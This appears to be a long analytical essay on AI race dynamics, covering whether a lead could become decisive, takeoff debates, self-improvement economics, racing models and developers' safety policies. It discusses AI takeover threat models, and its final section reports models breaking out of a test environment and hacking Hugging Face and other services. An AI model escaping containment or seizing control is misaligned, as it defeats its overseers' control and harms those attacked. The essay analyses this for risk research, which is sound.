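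To estimate typical head starts, he looked at Cold War races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The gap was one month for putting a person in space, 49 months for the atomic bomb and 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A head start of a few months to a few years is therefore normal, which is longer than a fast transition and shorter than a slow one.

The outcome is less obvious when the transition takes about a year. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, so the two projects' transitions overlap for six months. In Bostrom's example, an AI needs nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and only three more to become superintelligent. The leader finishes in month 12, but its rival doesn't reach the nine-month point until month 15. The leader could use those three months to shut the rival down.

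The late burst follows from his model of progress:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving the AI / difficulty of improving it

Once the AI supplies most of the effort, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. In one of his illustrations, people double an AI's ability every 18 months until it reaches that point, and the next doubling takes only 7.5 months. Without self-improving design, this acceleration doesn't happen, and a project could get a decisive lead only by discovering something its rivals don't have or by accumulating an advantage over several years.

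### Whether a small team can jump ahead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that a small team with a key insight could get far ahead of everyone else. Paul Christiano thinks this is unlikely in a field where many people already work. One person can make a big jump when few people work on a problem, but when a lot of money is at stake, thousands of people look for improvements and find the easy ones first, so progress becomes smooth.

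Christiano accepts that new ideas matter, but he argues that a new technology is usually worse than the old one at first. In an important field, people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, so many organisations are working on it by then. His examples are solar power, digital computers and deep learning.

In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter, he also estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. It would then produce about $10 trillion, still only a modest share of the world's output. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute alone, so it would need to become about 250 times as productive to reach the same $10 trillion. That is still a far larger gain in efficiency than any developer has kept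 to itself.

One reader objected that a project doesn't need half the world's economy if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others produce. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which also requires soldiers and equipment. He thought a government was more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to get away with stealing the world's resources.

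Start-ups are an obvious counterexample to Christiano's model, because small companies sometimes beat large ones that had every incentive to win. His defenders can answer that the successful start-ups were working on neglected problems. But a critic pointed out that people can always say this afterwards by defining the field narrowly enough. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If a small team built a powerful AI with some new technology, people could likewise say that the technology had been neglected.

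There are two good replies to the objection. First, a few spectacular successes don't show that start-ups as a group are much better at innovation, since the start-ups that fail have to be counted too. Second, a successful start-up may be worth billions of dollars within a few years, but a company that could rival the rest of the world would need trillions. Developing self-driving cars, for example, has depended less on a clever idea than on raising billions to hire engineers and buy equipment.

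The critic still has a point about software, where turning an idea into a working product takes less time than in most industries. Christiano himself isn't certain of a gradual transition. He gave about a 30 percent chance that the world economy would double in one year without first doubling over four years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario.

The assumption of known architectures largely settles this dispute in Christiano's favour, because it rules out an insight into intelligence that only one team has. Even reinforcement learning for reasoning, the closest recent parallel, kept OpenAI ahead only briefly. Small teams are also likely to miss methods that help only at scale, so a jump within known architectures is more likely to come from a large developer.

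### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about how AI might develop, argued in a 2019 post that AI could lead to domination even if progress is as smooth as Christiano expects. He started from the slogan that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During the industrial era, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it. Steam-powered ironclads made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910.

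Change that once took 30 years would take 3 years if progress became 10 times as fast, and about 4 months if it became 100 times as fast. Leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo therefore estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would be able to dominate the world even after gradual progress.

His critics questioned the history. One argued that the Germany of 1939, if moved to 1910, would have run out of fuel because nobody could have supplied enough. The same critic pointed out that the United States was roughly 30 years ahead of Afghanistan in weapons when it invaded in 2001, but still lost the war politically.

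Christiano objected that a project which keeps its technology to itself earns less than competitors that sell theirs, so it can buy fewer chips. If Anthropic did this today, it would lose the revenue that pays for its research compute.

A developer can avoid part of this cost by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models in the same way, although distillation lets competitors copy some of what the models can do. A government can instead tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project, which then doesn't need customers. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

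The most damaging criticism came from Kokotajlo himself, who wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 100 ideas its competitors lack, and the competitors discover 10 a month, they will need 10 months to catch up. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, they will need only one month.

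A three-year lead therefore shrinks to about four months when progress becomes ten times faster, while Kokotajlo's argument requires a lead of three years. To keep a three-year lead, the project would have to multiply its stock of secret ideas by ten during the transition, which is about as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century. This is even harder if most new ideas are public, because competitors get those too.

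Kokotajlo still thinks domination is possible. He suggests that a company producing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have a large enough advantage. Such a share is easier to imagine in 2026, when a handful of companies do much of the leading research, than it was in 2019. He also points out that small groups have often gained control of large ones, so a company might take over a government through lobbying and activism without fighting it. He mainly fears that an AI would take over the company first.

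### What a lag in months is worth

The measured lags between leaders and followers are mostly four to eight months. To see what such a lag means, suppose that the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months. A leader that is L months ahead can then complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L / D)

The table gives this factor for three doubling times. Seven months is METR's older estimate for task length, four is closer to recent progress, and two would be a further acceleration.

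| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |
| 20 months | 7 | 32 | 1,024 |

Faster progress does not always make the leader stronger, because followers usually speed up too. If everyone's progress doubles in speed, the doubling time falls from four months to two, but a twelve-month lag also falls to six, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of 8. Reading across a row and concluding that faster progress always helps the leader would repeat Kokotajlo's error.

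If the leader's model can complete a 40-hour task, a factor of 2 means that a rival's model can complete a 20-hour one. The rival's customers can split the job in half and have an engineer check the work in between. With a factor of 8, the rival's model can complete only a 5-hour task, so customers have to split the job into eight parts and the engineer has to check the work seven times. The rival may then lose most of the market for long projects but still sell plenty of short tasks at a lower price.

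Customers who need long projects done may have no other supplier, so the leader can charge them more, but only until a rival reaches the same task length. If the leader stops improving and a rival's task length doubles every four months, an eightfold lead disappears within a year.

A factor of 8 doesn't directly give a company power over a state. A company whose AI can complete a year-long software project, while a government's can complete only six weeks of work, would have a great advantage in designing software and perhaps in breaking into computers. But the government would still have the police, the army and the power to cut off the company's electricity. To dominate the government, the company would have to use its advantage in software to gain control over them before anyone stopped it.

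Some readers of Grace's summary thought that a few hundred Spaniards had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with superior technology. Others replied that the Spaniards had many local allies and brought diseases to which they were immune. The example supports Kokotajlo's view that a small group doesn't need to outweigh an empire to conquer it. It is much weaker evidence that better technology alone would have been enough.

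### Whether known architectures allow a decisive lead

A lead would be decisive if it gave its holder a large advantage in an ability that matters for power, if rivals had too little time to respond, and if no government could step in. With known architectures, each condition is possible to some degree, but it is hard for all three to hold at once.

Large gaps are most likely in abilities without a natural ceiling, such as completing long tasks. In conversation, the leaders were nearly equal in March 2026, with the top four companies within 25 rating points of each other, according to Stanford HAI. At that gap, users would prefer the first company's answer to the fourth's only about 54 percent of the time. Conversation ratings are a poor guide to military or scientific ability, but they show that a developer can have a leading model without a large advantage in everything.

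Hacking is more relevant to power, and the best open-weight models have been only about four to seven months behind at it. A company could do serious damage in that time, but it would need a much longer lead to keep control of other countries.

Even a very capable AI may give its developer little power if other people control most of its copies. Grace points out that an AI could be worth more than all human labour without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because thousands of organisations would be using it for their own purposes. This applies to a developer that sells access to its model, as long as it lets customers use it.

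A lead in compute is harder to close quickly than a lead in methods, because rivals can reproduce many methods within months but may wait more than a year for the chips and data centres they order. But a long lead isn't decisive by itself. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months and didn't use them to take over the world. One of Grace's readers doubted that it could have done so even if it had tried, since the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry.

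RAND describes a disagreement about how long an early lead in general AI would last. In one view, AI spreads as earlier technologies did, so rivals can invest and imitate, and only how fast they catch up is uncertain. In the other, a leader can entrench itself, and an early advantage could permanently limit its rivals' ability to compete. The lags measured so far fit the first view better, but they cover only models that others have already matched.

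Governments are the main reason to doubt that a company could dominate the world with known architectures. The more a developer depends on scale, the more it needs huge data centres, electricity and suppliers, all of which a government can find and disrupt. Bostrom expected governments to watch the largest projects and perhaps nationalise them, and thought small, secret ones would be harder to detect. Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, so a government could put pressure on the companies that supply them.

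A government that can intervene may not be willing to. In September 2026, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump had dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. A government that wants its companies to win may also support the leading company instead of restraining it. Together, the government and the company could then have a decisive advantage over other countries, even if the company could never have one over its own government.

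### If AI speeds up its own development

Much of this depends on AI contributing only modestly to its own development. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. The leader's AI can then complete tasks 3.4 times as long as the follower's can. If the leader's AI speeds up its own development so that its doubling time falls to two months, while the follower's stays at four, the ratio grows to 27 within a year. If the follower speeds up just as much, the ratio stays at 3.4 and the lag falls to three and a half months.

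It therefore matters a great deal whether only the leader speeds up. A developer that sells its best models also gives competitors better research assistants, at least where its terms and safeguards allow that. If it keeps them in-house, it can use them before anyone else. The compute available to run them matters too. In Anthropic's scenarios, as The Decoder reports them, a company of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. A medium-sized developer would then need fewer employees but more chips to run the AI that replaced them.

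As AI progress accelerates, rivals can use AI to catch up faster, but courts and parliaments still need time to deliberate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid progress would force people to make important decisions much faster than their institutions were designed for. Kokotajlo similarly expects spying and leaks to speed up less than AI research, which would help a leader keep its secrets. He isn't sure this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

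### How much AI contributed in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works without humans). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

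Claude was at level 4 for 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at level 3 or higher for more than 90 percent and had not reached level 5 in any area. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time.

These figures show a rapid change in who does the work, but they don't measure how much faster the work gets done. If 26 percent of the working time disappeared and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. If 90 percent disappeared, it would be 10 times as fast. The people doing the remaining work then limit the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this is already happening at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become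 the constraint.

A better measure is whether each improvement in AI leads to enough further improvement to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for this. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating by itself, without more staff or chips, if

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

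- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent.
- The effect of AI on research is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable.
- The effect of algorithms on AI is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient.

If the product is 0.6, a 1 percent improvement leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 percent. If the product is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last. The statistician I.J. Good claimed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an "intelligence explosion". If an explosion requires a product above 1, that doesn't follow, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them.

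Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to accelerate in a self-sustaining way, AI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rough calculation from how much AI reportedly helps engineers gives about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. OpenAI's best score rose by about 11 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At 9 percent per point, that gain would make research about 2.6 times as productive, compared with the 4.7 times or so needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

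METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself. Extra chips and staff may also explain part of the increase. But the 9 percent is a rough estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

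A weaker loop can still help the leader. Suppose two developers keep all their methods secret, one puts twice as much effort into research as the other, and the return to research is 1. Without help from AI, the developer doing more research would eventually have algorithms twice as efficient as the other's. With a loop at 0.6, the condition implies that they would be 2^(1 / 0.4), or about 5.7, times as efficient. This overstates the likely gap, because developers do learn from one another, but it shows that a leader could gain a great deal from AI long before progress accelerated by itself.

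An acceleration could also stop after it begins. AI may be unable to replace good human judgement about which experiments to run, or developers may lack the chips to run them. Some improvements have a limit. For example, if a program already uses a chip at half of its possible efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI progress may come in spurts. If training consists of two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total cost falls only by about half, because the other step costs as much as before. Progress then slows until AI can improve that step as well.

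AI may also become much better at research whose results are easy to check, such as making programs run faster, without improving nearly as much at other work. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while the wider economy changed little. A developer might then be far ahead in training AI efficiently but have no comparable advantage in the abilities needed to dominate a state.

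## How the size and source of a lead change the incentive to be careful

A lead far too small to let a developer dominate a state can still affect how much time the developer spends making its AI safe. Testing a model and studying its failures take staff, chips and months, and rivals can use those months to catch up.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. The model has five variables:

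- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as the speed at which a firm could develop the AI, given its talent, money and other resources, if it took no precautions.
- s is the team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
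- µ is the highest possible capability. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and µ.

The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team has to set its safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It then succeeds with a probability of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader therefore doesn't pay as long as

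s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to try to overtake it, so it chooses s = Δ / e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

For example, suppose that full precautions take ten months, the leader is two months ahead (Δ = 0.2) and enmity is 0.5. If the leader sets its safety level at 0.5, its rival can win with a level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth nearly 0.3 to the rival, more than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader finish. If the leader sets its level at 0.4 instead, winning and staying behind are both worth 0.2 to the rival, so it has no reason to cut its own precautions to win. The leader therefore takes four of the ten months of precautions, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. With a five-month lead, it could take all ten.

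At maximum enmity, the leader can spend exactly as many months on precautions as it is ahead. The table gives the risk of disaster in that case, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might draw. The values follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Highest capability (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
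| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

When capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk because the top two are closer together. The average gap between those two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Lower enmity reduces the risk. Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling µ, so it cuts the risk for two teams at µ = 2 from 42 to 23 percent.

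The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their relative positions. A leader that discovers a close rival cuts back on precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing about its position chooses precautions for the average case. Adding teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. At µ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only teams with low capability take risks, and such a team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

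### The rival that matters

The model implies that a developer whose chips kept it a year ahead of everyone else would take full precautions if they required ten months. It would skimp if its lead were small compared with the time skimping could save. A scale advantage can therefore make a race safer, but only if it separates the leader from the second-placed team.

A tenfold advantage over a medium-sized developer doesn't give a leader much room to be careful when closer rivals could overtake it. The five largest American developers are within a factor of three of one another in compute, and a new model typically stays on top for about seven weeks. At maximum enmity, a seven-week lead covers about a sixth of a ten-month programme of precautions. The model therefore suggests that OpenAI's lead over Anthropic affects its caution far more than its lead over Mistral does. This is an inference,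 because the model draws all teams' capabilities evenly from a single range and doesn't represent a tight group of leaders with others far behind.

The incentive to be careful depends as much on the cost of precautions as on the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety tests lawmakers have proposed might cost a developer $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. If making a model fully safe cost so little, even a lead of a few days would be enough to do it. But tests can only reveal problems, and nobody knows how long the most important ones would take to fix.

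### What later models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that cuts safety very slightly can go from certain defeat to certain victory. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* identifies this jump as the cause of the race to the bottom. Several later models remove the jump by assuming that a lead improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

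A country's incentive to race depends on how much worse it is to come second than first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives racing an 85 percent chance of avoiding disaster and values a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 1 − W. Suppose that a disaster is worth 0 and that two countries are equally likely to win if both hold back. If W is 0.2, holding back is worth 0.9 to each country, while racing is worth at most 0.85, even to a country that is certain to win. If W is 1, holding back is worth only 0.5, so a country does better by racing if that raises its chance of winning to 60 percent (0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51).

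Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safety a month's delay must buy before a competing developer accepts it. The threshold is

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving any payoff a month later.
- κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize.
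- π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

With Gan's values of 3, 0.25 percent, 0.075 and 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. A developer accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding disaster by about 9 percent (for example, from 50 to 54 percent). If a rule bound all three, none could gain on the others, and the threshold would be only 0.25 percent.

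Most of the difference comes from κ. At Gan's value, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. If κ were half as large, competing developers would put 8 percent of their compute into capability research instead of 50 percent, and the risk of disaster would fall from 75 to 49 percent. These figures are illustrative. Gan also assumes that AI speeds up its own development. The assumption of known architectures excludes this, but the formula for the threshold holds either way.

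The real value of κ may be modest, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue after starting years later. But the developers in Gan's model are identical, so it doesn't show how a developer that is already ahead would behave.

Researchers also disagree about whether the size of a possible catastrophe makes developers more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it doesn't. However bad the catastrophe, it would hurt both developers, so it cancels out when each compares moving first with waiting.

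Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion because their two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The risk rises with the distance between the best AI and what safety research can handle, so a leader that slows down makes itself safer too. Three numbers determine the outcome. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. The risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate λ, then has two thresholds:

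- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and perpetual racing isn't.

In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and λ = 0.9. The leader is slightly ahead and considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down only gives up the lead, and earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. But if the rival will slow down after catching up, the same decision leads to permanent safety. A leader that is already far beyond what safety research can handle never stops, because the wait would be too long.

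In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about rivals makes restraint easier, because a firm that can hide its best internal models can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once and can't punish one another afterwards.

More resources can also make developers more careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on risk changes direction at a critical market size. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm with few competitors may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk.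 In larger markets, firms may race even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

UChicago News also reports that if one developer credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the number of developers, N. When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving developer would have anyway. With two developers, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that amount, and with five, more than 15 times. If one of Gan's three developers almost stops capability research, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. This reduces risk by 27 percent as much as if all three stopped.

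### Spending a lead

A developer can use its lead to work on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety research advances half as fast as capability does at full speed, a leader that is three months beyond what is safe has to pause for six months. If its rival is eight months behind and keeps its usual pace, the leader is still two months ahead when it resumes.

The remaining lead is the original lead minus the product of the pause's length and the rival's pace. It depends heavily on that pace, as the table shows for an eight-month lead.

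| Rival's pace during the pause | Lead left after six months | Longest pause before the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Half its usual pace | 5 months | 16 months |
| Usual pace | 2 months | 8 months |
| One and a half times its usual pace | None (1 month behind) | 5.3 months |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He says that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Open-weight followers are four to eight months behind the leaders, and the leaders' closest rivals are only weeks behind, so no leader could delay that long on its own without losing its place.

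Research time is also more useful at some points in a race than at others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing shortens the period in which researchers can study AI at each level of capability. They would probably learn more about dangerous AI from six months with a nearly dangerous model than from six months with a much weaker one. A leader therefore has a reason to save its lead until late in the race, although it may have lost that lead by then.

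### Methods leak and chips age

Suppose two developers each have four times as much effective compute as a rival, one because it has four times as many chips and the other because its methods are four times as efficient. Both stop capability research for six months but keep buying chips at the same rate as the rival. If the rival finds better methods in the meantime, the developer with more chips can copy them when it resumes and regain its fourfold advantage. The developer with more efficient methods may lose its advantage because the rival may have matched those methods by then. Rivals needed about four months to match o1's kind of reasoning and seven to approximate AlphaFold 2, so six months could be enough. These are extreme cases, since most leads come from both chips and methods.

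A lead in chips shrinks if the leader stops buying them. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute expands fourfold a year while the leader buys nothing, the gap falls to 5 to 1 after six months and 2.5 to 1 after a year, and it disappears after about twenty months. The rival's chips will also be newer and more efficient. If a pause reduced the leader's revenue, the leader might have to stop buying chips even if it wanted to continue.

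If the leader does keep buying, a pause may cost it much less than the pause's length. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much research compute doubles the pace of progress. On those assumptions, the equations give these delays to an eighteen-month project:

- Stopping capability research for the first six months delays completion by 2.4 months, because the developer then restarts with twice as many chips.
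- Stopping for six months after a year of work delays it by 4.4 months.
- Halving the compute for capability research throughout delays it by 4.1 months.

An eight-month lead would cover any of these. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that developers would lose less ground than one might expect by giving up a large share of their compute. But early pauses lose little ground because the most capable models don't exist yet, and they may be less useful for the same reason. The calculation also assumes that chips can make up for lost time, which may be wrong if progress depends on long experiments that researchers have to run one after another.

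Fast leaks can also reduce developers' incentive to race. Gan finds that if every developer published its discoveries immediately and all worked from one shared frontier, they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, because none could get ahead. Sharing methods alone wouldn't have this effect, since the developer with the most chips could still build a better model with the same methods.

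### Whether followers slow down with the leader

In the table above, the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's, but followers learn from leaders. mtslive's *America First* points out a tension between two common American claims: that Chinese developers progress mainly by copying American models, and that they would take the lead if American developers slowed down. If the first is true, the second may be false, and the United States could slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. The essay calls its argument speculation.

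ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow the Americans. It compares the Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because distillation is only one of the ways they benefit from following. An essay published by Lawfare argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because knowledge about AI leaks so easily.

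The reply is that followers have chips and capable researchers of their own. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, argues that answers from a stronger model mainly help to start reasoning training, and that the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, which doesn't train on another model's answers. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a developer can skip the stronger model's answers altogether, although training was less efficient and the model behaved oddly.

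It is harder to build varied tasks that a model can't cheat on and to check its answers reliably, and a developer has to do both itself. According to the post, American companies pay human experts billions of dollars for worked solutions. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but they get solutions from other models because it is much cheaper.

Kyle Chan, who testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, described Chinese developers as combining distillation with their own efficiency research. That description probably fits the evidence best. The sources show that followers learn from leaders and can also make progress without them. Any estimate of how much followers would slow down if leaders stopped, including ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months, is a guess, because no leader has stopped for long enough to test it.

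The effect would also depend on what the leader had already released. Epoch AI points out that copying mainly helps a developer catch up. So if a leader paused after releasing its best model, its followers could close most of the gap at their usual pace and would slow down only as they caught up.

If the leader instead holds back a finished model, followers have less to learn from at first. ChinaTalk therefore argues that delaying releases by six months would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. The delay gives the developer more time to test the model, but it doesn't slow capability research. If the developer keeps building more powerful models in-house, its safety researchers may be no closer to keeping up.

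## What developers have done with their leads, and what makes a joint slowdown possible

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to use. All three have made some of their precautions depend on what competitors do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their training, so their conduct can be compared with their promises for the first time.

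### When Anthropic promises to wait

Anthropic's original 2023 policy tied pauses only to the company's own readiness. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary precautions.

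Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, replaced that commitment. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It still recommends strict precautions for the whole industry, but no longer promises to follow all of them unilaterally.

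Its promises that refer to competitors now cover three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
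| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That may well be the most likely case, since a new model typically leads for about seven weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps both the table and this addition.

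The definition of "highly capable" restricts the promises further. Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the doubling seems likely to lead to even faster progress. In Anthropic's example, developers who normally triple both their compute and their efficiency in a year gain a factor of 9 in effective compute, and at double the pace they would gain a factor of 81.

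Anthropic says it wants this threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The promise to spend a lead on safety therefore takes effect roughly when the assumption of known architectures and no self-improving design stops holding. Before then, a developer with a year's lead would have no obligation under the first row of the table.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up when it changed its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who pushed for the change points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive change. The commenter's argument is stronger, because a developer that may rewrite a promise still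 has to do so in public.

A stronger defence of the change is that it reduces Anthropic's incentive not to declare a model dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, such a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. But the new policy creates a similar problem, because Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead and didn't specify how many months that means.

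### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tied its precautions to competitors' safeguards rather than to its own lead. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

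Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision. It does let one careless release weaken precautions elsewhere, even if the careless developer is far behind. But if a competitor with equally good safeguards overtook OpenAI, that wouldn't give OpenAI a reason to lower its own. The provision may not last, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

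Google DeepMind expressed a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards help society much less if only one developer uses them, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

### What stopped in 2026

The first pause followed an accident. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of task before resuming it.

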